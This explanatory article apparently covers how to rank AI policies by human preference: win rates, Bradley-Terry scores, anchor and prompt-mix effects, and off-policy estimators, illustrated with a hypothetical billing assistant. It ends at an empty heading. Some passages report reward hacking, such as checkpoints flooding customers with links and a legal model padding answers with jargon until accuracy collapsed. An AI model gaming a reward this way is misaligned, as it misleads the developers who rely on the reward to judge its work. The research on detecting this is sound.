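# Ranking candidate AI policies by human preference when the true objective is unknown

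## What it means to rank policies by human judgment

Ranking policies by human judgment means ordering several versions of an AI system by how much people prefer their outputs. Developers use it when they must choose between versions and have no numerical measure of quality they trust. It works for any system whose behaviour a person can observe and compare, such as a chatbot or a robot controller. Much of its vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error from a numerical reward.

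### Policies, checkpoints and returns

Suppose a company uses an assistant, called the incumbent, to answer customers' questions about their bills. Its engineers have built four possible replacements, A, B, C and D, and can deploy one or none.

Each of the five is a policy, which is a rule for choosing what to do or say in each situation. For a language model, the situation is the conversation so far, and the rule assigns a probability to every possible reply. The same policy may therefore answer the same question well one time and badly the next, so any claim about its quality is about how good its replies are on average.

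A is a newly trained model. B, C and D are checkpoints, copies that the engineers saved after 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 steps of a single training run that started from the incumbent. The latest checkpoint is not necessarily the best. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained models to write stories and rated the checkpoints with a fixed AI judge. In one run, the rating peaked at 803 and had fallen to 501 by step 460.

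The standard way to compare policies is by expected return. In the notation of Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a reward function R gives a number to each action a in each state s. The return of a whole episode τ (a conversation, say, or a robot's attempt at a task) adds these numbers up, with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that can make later rewards count for less. The expected return J of a policy π is the average over all the episodes it might produce:

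R(τ) = Σₕ γʰ R(sₕ, aₕ)  and  J(π) = E[R(τ)]

The policy with the highest J ranks first, so the order depends on the reward values somebody chose. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh et al., 2025) uses the example of a self-driving car whose reward function gives 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A car that arrives safely nine times in ten and crashes the tenth time earns 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 on average, so it ranks above a car that stays parked, though few passengers would agree with that ranking. To reverse the order, the engineer would have had to set the crash penalty above 90, and nobody can derive that number from the task.

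### Why expected return may be no use

Nobody at the billing company has written down what a good answer is worth, which is normal. Zhang and Ying observe in *Sign-SZPO* that the true reward function is usually unknown and that domain experts build a stand-in by hand, hoping it will lead to the same behaviour.

Building a stand-in for the true objective is hard even for specialists. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, asked 11 reinforcement-learning practitioners to set the eight weights of the reward function for Lunar Lander, a simple game in which a craft must land on a pad between two flags. For pairs of recorded landings, five of them saw the return their weights gave each landing and which one an expert preferred. Policies trained on their final rewards reached the pad 20% of the time. The other six also saw a running score for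 how well their weights agreed with the expert's preferences, and their policies reached it 63% of the time. The groups were tiny and the standard errors were close to 20 percentage points, so the size of the gap is very uncertain. Still, the people without the score made about 50 adjustments each on a toy problem, and their landers mostly missed the pad. That isn't encouraging for anyone trying to score something less clear-cut, such as a reply to an angry customer.

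Instead of pricing answers, the company can show a person two answers to the same question and record which one they think is better, which is called a preference label. A policy's win rate against the incumbent is the share of questions on which people prefer the policy's answer to the incumbent's. The win rate depends on the opponent and the set of questions.

Suppose the engineers wrote a stand-in reward anyway: one point for each help page the assistant links to, up to three, plus two points if the customer sends no further message. In the incumbent's logs both things went with good service. The engineers then trained B, C and D to raise the total. These invented figures show how that could turn out:

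| Checkpoint | Links per conversation | No further message | Expected return | Win rate against incumbent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B (1,000 steps) | 1.0 | 60% | 2.2 | 62% |
| C (2,000 steps) | 1.8 | 75% | 3.3 | 41% |
| D (3,000 steps) | 2.9 | 90% | 4.7 | 30% |

The policies rank D, C, B by return and B, C, D by human preference. The longer training went on, the more the assistant overwhelmed customers with links, and a customer who gives up sends no further messages, just like one who has been helped.

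*Better Call Reward* (Sahoo and Shenk, 2026) reports a similar case from a real training run. Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight language model, was trained on yes-or-no legal questions with a reward that counted citations, legal jargon and length. The average reward rose from about −0.5 to 1.7, while accuracy on 320 test questions fell from 50% to 7.2%. On the 35 or so questions the model still answered, it was right 66% of the time, against 56% before, so it had not obviously become worse at law. But the reward favored length beyond the 256-token output limit, so most responses were cut off before the line with the answer. Anyone ranking the untrained and trained models by that reward would have deployed the trained one.

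A stand-in reward can be inaccurate and still rank policies correctly. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a stand-in that equals the true reward plus a constant, which makes every value wrong but preserves the order. Errors cause problems when they favour the behaviour that training then increases. For the same reason, a fairly high average correlation with human ratings is only weak evidence that a stand-in is safe to optimise. *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (Choi, Nam and Lee, 2026) shows that two stand-ins can correlate about equally well with human ratings and still yield different gains in human-rated quality once a developer optimises against them. Optimisation moves the policy towards outputs that the stand-in scores highly, and the overall correlation does not show how good those particular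 outputs are.

### Three routes to a preference ranking

The company can get its preference labels, or a substitute for them, by reusing judgments it already has, using a model that predicts judgments, or asking people for new comparisons of the policies.

Reusing stored judgments is an instance of off-policy evaluation, which means estimating how one policy would do from data that another policy produced. The incumbent, which produced the data, is the logging policy, and each candidate in turn is the target policy. Bhargava, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Off-Policy Evaluation from Logged Human Feedback*, studied how to use people's rankings of one model's responses to estimate how a different model would do, without collecting new labels. One of their methods reweights the stored judgments, which requires knowing how probable each stored response is under both policies. If candidate A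 gives a stored answer a probability of 10% and the incumbent gave it 2%, that judgment counts five times, and a few such judgments can decide the estimate. The estimate gets noisier as the policies become more different, so the method should work better for B, a light revision of the incumbent, than for A, which is a different model. The company only needs to rank the candidates, and Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Supervised Off-Policy Ranking*, point out that accurate estimates are sufficient but not necessary for a correct ranking.

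Predicted judgments come either from a reward model, which developers train on preference labels to score outputs, or from an AI judge, a language model that picks the better of two outputs. Both are attractive because they are much cheaper than human judgments. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) compared human and machine labelling of TikTok comments for hate speech, and found that a human label cost 8.3 cents and a language model's label 0.1 cents. (Labelling a comment is simpler than comparing two answers, so the prices for comparisons will differ.) But predicted judgments can introduce systematic error, because a model's preferences may differ from those of the company's customers. In *DSArena* (2026), Sun, Huang and colleagues had three language models judge 500 pairs of data-analysis reports that users had also judged. Users chose the report with more figures 13.0% more often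 than the models did on average, and the one with more pages 11.3% more often. The models chose the analysis with more tool calls and more generated files more often than users did. A candidate that produces more figures would therefore do better with those users than with those models.

Fresh head-to-head votes avoid both difficulties, since people compare the actual outputs of the actual candidates, but they take time and money. Sun and colleagues needed four months to gather 2,038 votes from 779 users on 12 models. Twelve models make 66 pairs, so an even spread would have given each pair about 31 votes, enough to estimate a win rate near 50% only to within about 18 points either way. For the billing company, four candidates and an incumbent make ten pairs, so 200 votes on each pair would take 2,000 votes. The cost depends on who votes. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), crdworkers labelling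 the meaning of the word "they" cost $40.98 per 100 examples, or $93.33 per 100 usable examples, because the researchers also had to pay the workers whose answers they discarded. At the higher rate, 2,000 votes would cost about $1,900. If the assistant advised cancer patients, the voters would have to be oncologists, whose time *Metric Match* (2026) puts at up to $500 an hour. At 15 minutes per comparison, the same 2,000 votes would cost up to $250,000.

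### From single votes to one score

A vote concerns two policies, and a ranking has to place all of them. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each policy i a single score βᵢ and sets the probability that people prefer i to j as

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(βᵢ − βⱼ))

The difference between two policies' scores is the log-odds that the first beats the second. Because these differences add, the odds multiply. Say A beats B in 60% of comparisons, which is odds of 1.5 to 1, and B beats C in 70%, which is odds of about 2.33 to 1. Under the model, A must then beat C at odds of 1.5 × 2.33 = 3.5 to 1, or about 78% of the time, even if nobody has compared the two. Real votes can break this rule, in which case no set of scores reproduces them exactly.

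Only the differences between scores matter, so the company can set any one score to any value. If the incumbent's score is 0, scores of 0.90 for A, 0.49 for B, −0.36 for C and −0.85 for D give win rates against the incumbent of 71%, 62%, 41% and 30%. The win rates for B, C and D match those in the table above.

The same formula underlies most reward models. In Kaufmann and colleagues' description, the developer replaces the two policies' scores with the returns of two episodes, then looks for the reward function that makes the recorded labels most probable. Zhang and Ying consider the assumption that preferences follow this formula restrictive, because human preferences are complicated. They assume only that a larger difference in return makes a preference for the higher-return episode more likely, by some unknown amount.

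### A good ranking can still pick the wrong policy

Suppose those four win rates are the truth, so that the correct order is A, B, C, D, and the company has only an estimate of it. Two measures of the estimate are in common use. Rank correlation compares the whole of the two orders. Spearman's version, for n policies without ties, is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a policy's true and estimated positions. It runs from −1 for a reversed order to 1 for a perfect one. Top-choice regret looks only at the decision: it is the value of the best available policy minus the value of the one that the estimate puts first. Two possible estimates show how far the measures can part:

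| Estimated order | Rank correlation | Policy chosen | Top-choice regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, A, C, D | 0.8 | B | 9 points |
| A, D, C, B | 0.2 | A | 0 points |

The order with the correlation of 0.8 makes only one mistake, but it leads the company to the wrong choice because it ranks A second. The other order is nearly worthless as a description of the four policies, yet it leads to the right choice. If the company can test the top two before committing, the first order's mistake no longer matters, because A is on the shortlist. Researchers measure how far a shortlist falls short with regret@k, the gap in value between the best policy overall and the best of the top k. *Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports rank correlation and shortlist regret for such two-stage choices, and treats top-choice regret as what ultimately matters for picking the best policy.

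In practice, too, a method that ranks models well can select a poor one. *Good Rankings, Poor Choices?* (2026) compared six methods for choosing a vision-language model from text alone. Methods that did better on one standard ranking score tended to select worse models. The Kendall correlation between the two orderings of the methods, which compares how many pairs are in the same and opposite order, was −0.83. Six methods is a small sample, but a developer who had picked one by its ranking score would have picked badly. *NEX* (2026), a technique for ranking language models without access to correct answers, shows a milder mismatch. Over 20 trials, its scores had a mean correlation of 0.778 with true accuracy, and its top choice was on average 2.67 percentage points below the best model. Its top-three hit rate was only 7 in 20. This pattern would be expected if several of the best models were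 similarly accurate, so that picking the wrong one made little difference.

Computing regret requires knowing each policy's true value. *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) could measure that value by running every policy in its actual environment and adding up the rewards. The billing company has no reward it trusts. It could treat the win rate among all its customers as the true value, and regret would then measure lost preference, but people can prefer an answer that gets the bill wrong. Sahoo and Shenk warn, though they did not test this on readers, that a lay reader will take text full of case citations and Latin phrases as authoritative whether or not it is correct. If they are right, people could vote for the same surface features that the stand-in rewarded.

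Whether the company should deploy the top-ranked policy depends on whether there are enough votes to tell A from B, whether stored or predicted judgments match what customers would say if asked, and whether what customers prefer also serves them. It also depends on how the policy compares with the current assistant. If the engineers had built only C and D, C would still have ranked first, even though customers would have preferred the current assistant to C 59% of the time.

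## Deciding what the ranking should measure

The billing company wants a ranking that agrees with human judgment, so it has to decide what counts as agreement. It could use win rates against the incumbent, or it could check each candidate against the preference labels already on file, which costs almost nothing. These measures can put different candidates first, and not every measure is defensible.

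### The case for win rate

In *Preference learning made easy*, Zhang and Ranganath (2025) ask which measures of a generative model follow from preference data alone. Their measure takes a policy, a distribution of prompts, a source of judgments and a fixed opponent, called the anchor, and returns one number. They impose two conditions on the measure.

Preference-consistency covers the simplest case, with one prompt, a policy that always gives the reply y, and an anchor that always gives the reply y₀. The policy's score must then rise with the probability that people prefer y to y₀. Without this condition, a policy that always gave the worse reply could get a high score.

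Under prevalence-consistency, if a policy acts like model M 30% of the time and like model N 70% of the time, its score must be 0.3 times M's score plus 0.7 times N's score. The same rule applies to mixtures of prompts and mixtures of anchors, so every comparison counts in proportion to how often it would come up.

Together these conditions leave only one kind of measure. On any prompt, a policy is a mixture of policies that always give the same reply, and a set of prompts is a mixture of single prompts. Prevalence-consistency therefore breaks the score into a weighted sum over every combination of prompt, reply and anchor reply, and preference-consistency fixes what each combination contributes. The result is

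score(π) = E[ h( P(y beats y₀ | x) ) ]

where the average runs over the prompts x, the policy's replies y and the anchor's replies y₀, and h is any strictly increasing function. If h leaves the probability unchanged, the score is the ordinary win rate. Say candidate B answers a question one way 75% of the time and another way 25% of the time, and people prefer those answers to the incumbent's 80% and 40% of the time. B's win rate on that question is 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.70.

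The argument here depends mostly on the mixture rule, which a developer could reasonably reject. For instance, the rule excludes ranking policies by the share of prompts on which they win less than a fifth of the time, a sensible measure if weak spots are the main worry. That measure adds an attitude to risk that the labels don't contain.

### Why accuracy on stored pairs fails

A quick test is to count how often a candidate gives the preferred reply in a stored pair a higher probability than the other reply. Zhang and Ranganath reject this test because it violates prevalence-consistency by counting a pair even if the candidate would rarely give either reply.

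One of their counterexamples has three possible replies, and I use invented figures to show how bad the failure can get. Reply a is correct and polite, b is correct but curt, and c is wrong. People prefer a to b 60% of the time, and either one to c 95% of the time. The stored pairs all come from an old model that gives a 60% of the time and b 40% of the time, so they never include c. A new candidate gives a 6% of the time, b 4% of the time and c 90% of the time. Because it gives a more often than b, in line with people's preference, no policy could do better on the stored pairs. But its win rate against the old model is 9.5%.

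Training losses have a similar problem. Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a common way to train a language model on preference labels without a separate reward model, and a developer might rank checkpoints by its loss. Zhang and Ranganath construct two policies where the one with the lower, better loss (0.59 versus 0.64) has a slightly lower win rate over the initial model (69% versus 70%). More data would not fix the order, because the example already uses exact preference probabilities and replies from the policies themselves. They also cite experiments in which accuracy on stored pairs correlated little with win rate.

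### The anchor, the prompts and the judges

A company that settles on win rate still has to choose an opponent. Suppose it tests A and B against X, the old assistant that the incumbent replaced, and against Y, a rival company's assistant:

| Candidate | Win rate against X | Win rate against Y |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 40% |
| B | 60% | 55% |

A ranks first if the anchor is X, and B ranks first if it is Y. This could happen if A is more often adequate and B is more often excellent, since an adequate answer beats X but only an excellent one beats Y. Using a mixture of both as the anchor just moves the decision elsewhere: A leads if X makes up more than 60% of the mixture, and B leads if it makes up less. (No set of Bradley-Terry scores allows such a reversal, but real votes can produce one, and can even produce cycles in which each policy loses to the next.)

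Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, measured how much the anchor matters for real models. They took 22 language models and 750 prompts from a benchmark called Arena-Hard, used each model in turn as the anchor, and compared the resulting rankings with one built from all 231 pairs. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the Kendall correlation was 0.957 when the anchor was Gemma 3 27B, a mid-ranked model, and 0.818 when it was o3, the strongest model in the set. Agreement with a ranking from human votes was much lower, at 0.48 on average, and o3 was again the worst anchor, at 0.324. o3 makes a poor anchor because it beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts, and a prompt on which every candidate loses doesn't show which candidate is better. A very weak anchor causes the same problem because every candidate beats it.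 The choice of anchor had about as much effect as the choice of judge.

For leaderboards, Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend a middling anchor. They advise against picking an arbitrary one when there are three or fewer models or a natural baseline exists. The incumbent is the billing company's natural baseline, because the company is deciding whether to replace it. But if A and B both beat the incumbent almost every time, the company will need votes that compare A with B directly.

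Stored data can also restrict the choice. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) treats the policy that wrote one of the two replies in each stored comparison as a particularly convenient anchor. The win rate against this policy does not depend on the Bradley-Terry model being true. It only requires data that show how often people prefer one reply to another, for the replies that the candidate and anchor policies give.

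The mix of prompts can reverse an order too. A and B beat the incumbent 71% and 62% of the time, but those averages could hide a large difference between types of question. Suppose 90% of customers ask routine questions and 10% dispute a bill:

| Candidate | Routine questions | Disputed bills | Actual mix (90/10) | Even mix (50/50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75% | 35% | 71% | 55% |
| B | 60% | 80% | 62% | 70% |

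Engineers have good reason to fill a test set with hard cases, because they learn most from them. But the raw average on such a set gives hard cases more weight than they have in real use, so ranking by it can favor the wrong assistant for the company's actual customers. Engineers can avoid this by weighting each type of question by its share of real traffic. If disputes matter more than their number suggests, the company can give them extra weight, but it should do so deliberately.

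The judges are harder to specify. Zhang and Ranganath point out that a developer can choose the prompts and the competing policies, but can influence the preferences only by choosing where to collect them. A customer may well prefer the answer that there is nothing to pay, while an accountant who can see the unpaid invoice prefers the other answer. Both votes legitimately record a preference, but a win rate from customers measures something different from a win rate from accountants.

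### When average reward gives the same order

The function h determines how much a lopsided preference counts. Under the plain win rate, moving a preference probability from 50% to 60% counts as much as moving it from 89% to 99%. If h converts probabilities to log-odds, the move from 89% to 99% counts about six times as much.

Averaging log-odds instead of win rates can change the ranking. Suppose a steady policy beats the anchor 60% of the time on every question, while an uneven one beats it 99% of the time on a fifth of the questions and 45% of the time on the rest. The steady policy has the higher average win rate, 60% to 55.8%, but the uneven policy has the higher average log-odds, 0.76 to 0.41.

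This matters to anyone who ranks policies by their average score from a reward model. If the Bradley-Terry model holds for individual replies, the log-odds that a reply y beats the anchor's reply y₀ are r(y) − r(y₀), where r is the reward. Averaging this over replies gives the policy's average reward minus the anchor's, and the anchor's average is the same for every candidate. So average reward ranks policies in the same order as average log-odds, whatever the anchor. It can rank them differently from the plain win rate, as the steady and uneven policies show. The two orders should seldom differ if most preference probabilities lie between about 30% and 70%, because log-odds are nearly linear in probability over that range.

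Zhang and Ranganath also prove that, under Bradley-Terry, the best possible policy is the same for every h and every anchor. That policy gives a highest-reward reply to every prompt. None of the company's candidates does this, so the result doesn't help rank them.

### A high win rate can hide serious harm

Imagine a candidate whose replies are slightly better than the incumbent's on 60% of prompts, slightly worse on 35% and badly harmful on 5%. Give these differences values of +1, −1 and −20. The candidate wins 60% of comparisons, and the average change in value is

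0.60 × 1 − 0.35 × 1 − 0.05 × 20 = −0.75

The company would be better off keeping the incumbent, as it would be whenever one harmful reply outweighs five small improvements. You can't tell from the votes whether it does, because they would be identical if the harm were −2 or −2,000.

Whitfill and Slocum (2025) prove in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that no procedure that uses only which reply won each comparison can always select the model the developer would most prefer. In their example, one model wins on two of three prompts with small improvements worth 0.2 each, and the other wins on the third by fixing a critical medical error, which is worth 100. A developer who cares mostly about style and one who cares mostly about safety could give the same answer on every pair of replies and still want different models, so the answers cannot identify the right one. This is compatible with Zhang and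 Ranganath's theorem. Win rate is the best summary of what the labels contain, but the labels don't record how much better the winning reply was.

A Bradley-Terry model estimates the strength of a preference from how often people express it, so fitting one does not recover how much each improvement matters. For example, almost everyone prefers a reply without an obvious spelling mistake to the same reply with one, and accurate health advice to dangerous advice. The model would therefore treat the two improvements as equally important.

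An obvious remedy is to ask voters how strongly they feel, as some developers already do. *Command A* (2025), a technical report on a language model for businesses, describes evaluations in which an average of 65 annotators compared replies to 800 prompts. They could rate either reply slightly or much better, or declare a tie, which counted as half a win. The models ranked in the same order whether the evaluation used strength of preference or plain wins and losses. This suggests that plain votes are adequate for ordinary differences in quality, but a scale that stops at "much better" is too coarse for rare disasters. If the harmful candidate above gets +1 on 60% of prompts, −1 on 35% and −2 on 5%, its average is +0.15, so it still looks like an improvement.

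Whitfill and Slocum use money instead, because it has no upper limit. They asked labelers how much they would pay to replace one reply with the other, and collected more than 25,000 such judgments. One high value, 6.34, was for replacing the spreadsheet error "#NAME?" with a proper answer to a programming question. A more formal explanation of "nuclear family" got 0.13. Labelers reported that pricing made each example take only 6 to 10% longer. A model trained on the prices predicted unseen prices with 56% less squared error than one trained on plain choices. Some of that advantage is unsurprising, since only one of the models had trained on prices, but it suggests the amounts carry real information.

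However, nobody actually paid, and people can only price harm they notice. A more practical safeguard for the billing company is to have an accountant mark the seriously harmful answers in a sample, and to report their frequency next to the win rate.

### Agreement with a policy's own replies

Bhargava and colleagues, whose work on reusing stored judgments came up earlier, measure agreement differently. A policy produces K replies to a prompt in order, and people rearrange them from best to worst. The policy's value is the chance that its own first reply is also the people's favourite, averaged over n prompts:

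V(π) = (1/n) Σₜ P(the policy's first reply to prompt t is the favourite among its K replies)

They justify this measure partly by analogy with search engines, where a standard test is whether the top result is the right one. The measure is also practical, because a developer can estimate it for a new policy from stored rankings without a reward model.

As a way to choose between policies it has a serious flaw: the only competition a policy faces is its own other replies. Take two policies that each have only two possible replies to a question, and let K be 2:

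| Policy | Its replies | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Poor | A bad reply first 90% of the time, a worse one first 10% of the time | 0.9 |
| Excellent | Either of two excellent replies first, 50% each | 0.5 |

People always prefer the bad reply to the worse one, so the poor policy agrees with them 90% of the time. The excellent policy agrees with them only half the time, whichever of its replies they prefer. A company that ranked policies by this measure would deploy the poor one, and would also reward policies for having a terrible second choice.

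An experiment by Bhargava and colleagues, using 500 prompts and replies from well-known language models, shows another symptom. The values for K = 2 were close to 0.5 for most prompts, so always guessing 0.5 gave a good estimate. A measure that stays near 0.5 does little to distinguish policies.

The flaw is smaller if every candidate orders the same fixed set of replies and people rank the whole set. The measure then becomes the probability that a policy gives the best reply in the set. If the set contains all four replies from the table, the poor policy scores 0 and the excellent one scores 0.5. This measure could suit an assistant that picks from prewritten answers. When candidates write their own answers, win rate against a common opponent is safer.

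### Asking people about whole policies

People can also judge a policy by its results, without reading any of its individual outputs. Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, tried this with rules for allocating donor hearts in the United States. Earlier studies asked people which of two patients should have priority, which Zilberstein and colleagues argue confuses means with ends. In their view, people should say what they want the system to achieve, and optimisation should find the rule that achieves it.

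Participants compared pairs of hypothetical policies, each described by six results, and chose one or answered "too close to call". In one pair, the interface showed a rise in one-year survival on the waiting list from 53.5% to 67.4% as 692 fewer deaths a year. The researchers assumed that each person values a policy by a weighted sum of the six results, u = Σ wᵢxᵢ, and used the answers to find the weights. At first, the program picked two policies that would be equally good under a central estimate of the weights, so that choosing either one would rule out a large share of the remaining possible weights. The 26 people who finished needed about 40 questions each.

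The researchers averaged the weights and trained a new policy to maximise the resulting score. They then simulated it on patient data from April to December 2019, alongside the current policy and a greedy one that gives each heart to the patient with the largest predicted gain in life-years:

| Result | Mean weight | Current | Greedy | New |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life-years gained per donor heart | 0.37 | 4.53 | 10.21 | 10.10 |
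| One-year survival without a transplant | 0.28 | 87.3% | 87.4% | 87.4% |
| Transplant within a year of listing | 0.12 | 45.4% | 47.8% | 47.5% |
| Transplant rate, disadvantaged communities | 0.09 | 58.8% | 60.8% | 66.2% |
| Transplant rate, patients who are hard to match | 0.10 | 58.5% | 56.2% | 59.5% |
| Miles travelled per heart | 0.04 | 610 | 745 | 731 |
| Score relative to the best possible in hindsight | | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.95 |

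This design accounts for harm directly, because a policy that kills more patients has a worse number in the survival row, and the weights determine how much of another benefit could make up for it. The same weights can rank any number of other policies without new votes, if someone can estimate the six results for each.

The new policy beats the current one on every row except distance, so almost any reasonable elicited weights would rank it higher. The weights matter more in the comparison with the greedy policy, which does slightly better on life-years and on transplants within a year. Someone who cared only about those two results would choose the greedy policy. The 0.95 also comes from the same weighted score that the researchers trained the new policy to maximise, so it shows that the optimisation worked. A direct vote between the finished policies would separately test which one people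 prefer.

There is moderate evidence that the weights capture what people want. On ten extra comparisons per person, the weights predicted 75.8% of the answers, or 80.0% excluding those where the person had said "too close to call". Language models that also saw participants' written explanations did no better than the weighted sum, predicting at most 79.2% of answers compared with its 82.3%. But only 13 participants wrote explanations, so the gap is about four answers out of 130.

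The participants came from academic communities, and more than half had doctorates. Another 22 people gave up, after about eight questions on average. Those who finished disagreed a good deal. Their weights on waiting-list survival averaged 0.28, with a standard deviation of 0.20. A simple average hides that disagreement, and patients on the waiting list might have different priorities.

Describing policies by their results also limits what people can object to. The researchers chose the six results in advance with clinical experts, and anything outside the list does not affect the ranking. A weighted sum cannot express a firm limit, such as a death rate that no other benefit could make acceptable. The results themselves depend on a simulator and on statistical models of how long each patient would live with and without a transplant.

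The billing company could describe each candidate by the share of bills it explains correctly, the number of customers who have to call back, and the number of customers it wrongly tells to pay. The company would need these figures for A, B, C and D before deploying any of them, so it would have to pay accountants to check a sample of each candidate's answers.

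## Estimating a new policy's standing from stored judgments

Suppose the billing company's incumbent has sometimes written two replies to the same question and asked the customer to choose between them, and the company has kept thousands of these votes. The company wants to estimate each candidate's win rate against the incumbent without collecting more votes. No customer has voted on a reply generated by a candidate, but the old votes still provide some information because the candidates could have written many of the same replies, with different probabilities.

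*Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) sets out three estimators for votes of this kind. In each vote, the incumbent gave replies y₁ and y₂ to a question, and z is 1 if the customer preferred y₁ and 0 if they preferred y₂. The candidate would give a reply y with probability π(y), and the incumbent gives it with probability π₀(y).

### The direct method

The engineers first fit a preference model to stored votes. It takes two replies and returns ĝ(y, y′), the predicted probability that people prefer y to y′. Then the engineers have the candidate answer the stored questions, and average the predicted probabilities that its replies beat the incumbent's:

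V_direct = mean of ½ [ĝ(y, y₁) + ĝ(y, y₂)], with y drawn from π

This estimate is unbiased if the preference model is correct for the candidate's replies. The engineers only have to run the candidate, and don't need to know how probable any reply is. But they fitted the model to the incumbent's replies, and the candidate may write replies that the model misjudges. More votes on the incumbent's replies won't necessarily fix that.

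*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proposes a fix for a similar problem in training, where the policy drifts away from the one that produced the labeled replies. When fitting the reward model, it weights each stored pair by the new policy's probability of producing that pair divided by the old policy's. The reward model then fits best on the kind of replies the new policy writes, but this helps only if the weights are reliable.

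### Importance weighting

The weights can also replace the preference model altogether. The importance weight of a reply is w(y) = π(y)/π₀(y), and the estimate is

V_weighted = mean of ½ [w(y₁)z + w(y₂)(1 − z)]

So each vote contributes half the weight of the winning reply. The weight is halved because the estimate uses each of the two replies in turn as a stand-in for the candidate's.

The estimate is unbiased because the incumbent's probabilities cancel. The incumbent gives reply y with probability π₀(y), and weighting the reply by π(y)/π₀(y) gives π₀(y) × π(y)/π₀(y) = π(y), so on average each reply counts in proportion to the candidate's probability of giving it. The method assumes nothing about what people like, but it needs correct probabilities under both policies, and the incumbent must have some chance of giving every reply the candidate might give.

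### The doubly robust combination

The doubly robust estimator starts from the direct estimate and uses the stored votes to correct it:

V_DR = V_direct + mean of ½ [w(y₁) − w(y₂)] × [z − ĝ(y₁, y₂)]

The last bracket is the preference model's error on a vote. An error matters more if the candidate gives one of the two replies much more often than the incumbent does.

This estimator is unbiased if either the preference model or the weights are correct. If the preference model is correct, z equals ĝ(y₁, y₂) on average for any two replies, so the correction averages zero whatever the weights are, and the direct estimate is already right.

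Now let the weights be correct and the preference model wrong. Write d(y, y′) for the true preference probability minus the predicted one. The probabilities for the two orders of a pair add up to 1, so d(y₂, y₁) = −d(y₁, y₂), and the correction averages

E ½ [w(y₁) d(y₁, y₂) + w(y₂) d(y₂, y₁)] = E[d(y, y′)], with y from π and y′ from π₀

That is the true win rate minus what the direct method gives on average. Adding it to the direct estimate leaves the true win rate. (The proof treats ĝ as fixed, so the engineers should fit it on different votes from the ones they average over.)

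A small invented case shows this in numbers. A question has a brief reply and a detailed one, and people prefer the detailed reply 70% of the time. The incumbent gives the detailed reply 20% of the time and the candidate gives it 70% of the time. If identical replies count as half a win, the candidate's true win rate is 60%. The correct weights are 0.7/0.2 = 3.5 for the detailed reply and 0.3/0.8 = 0.375 for the brief one. Let the wrong preference model call every pair a coin flip, and let the wrong weights come from a belief that the incumbent gives each reply half the time. With unlimited votes, the estimates would be:

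| Preference model | Weights | Direct | Weighted | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Wrong | Correct | 50% | 60% | 60% |
| Correct | Wrong | 60% | 41% | 60% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 50% | 41% | 53% |

In practice, the incumbent's probabilities and the preference model are both a little wrong. Xu and colleagues show that the remaining bias is then on the order of the product of the two errors. If the probabilities are typically off by 10% and the preference model by 10 points, the bias is roughly one point.

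They tested this on film reviews. The incumbent was a small language model fine-tuned on reviews, the candidate was the same model after further training to write positive ones, and a sentiment classifier supplied the votes. The candidate's true win rate was 68.1%. To make the preference model wrong, they replaced its predictions with random numbers. To make the weights wrong, they calculated them as if the model before fine-tuning had written the stored reviews. Over 500 simulations, the squared error fell substantially if either input was correct, and was close to zero with 1,500 votes if both were. With both wrong, it hardly improved beyond 800 votes. These results confirm the theory, but the conditions were favourable. A classifier's votes are far more consistent than a person's, and the candidate was a further-trained version of the incumbent.

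*Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues, 2026) uses related statistical methods to estimate scores for a whole ranking. Its framework covers Bradley-Terry scores, allows for ties and can use predictions from an AI judge.

### Weighting sets instead of ordered lists

Bhargava and colleagues developed direct, weighted and doubly robust estimators for data in which people rank several replies at once. The estimators measure how well a policy agrees with people about its own replies, which can favour a poor policy, but the team also found a useful way to make the weights less extreme.

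Suppose a question has three possible replies, a, b and c. The logging policy gives them with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the target policy with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The logging policy draws one reply, then draws a second from the remaining two, and shows both. It shows c and then b with probability 0.2 × 0.3/0.8 = 0.075. The target policy would do so with probability 0.5 × 0.3/0.5 = 0.3. A ranking of that list therefore gets a weight of 0.3/0.075 = 4.

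If people's ranking depends only on which replies they see, and not on the order in which they see them, there is no need to tell "c, then b" from "b, then c". The engineers can add up the probabilities of both orders under each policy and take the ratio of the sums:

| Replies shown | Weights of the two ordered lists | Weight of the set |
|---|---|---|
| a and b | 0.25 and 0.4 | 0.31 |
| a and c | 0.625 and 1.6 | 1 |
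| b and c | 2.5 and 4 | 3.2 |

The weights now run from 0.31 to 3.2 instead of from 0.25 to 4. The estimate becomes

V_set = mean of [ν(S)/ν₀(S)] × π(favourite | S)

where S is the set shown, ν(S) and ν₀(S) are the target and logging policies' probabilities of showing it in any order, and the last factor is the target policy's probability of the people's favourite divided by its total probability for the set. If people see b and c and prefer c, the ranking contributes 3.2 × 0.5/0.8 = 2. Using this factor removes a second source of noise, since it no longer matters which reply happened to come first.

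The gain is small when people see two of the three possible replies, and it grows as they see more of them. If they see all three, only one set is possible, so its weight is 1, while the ordered lists still have weights from 0.25 to 4.

### The early tests

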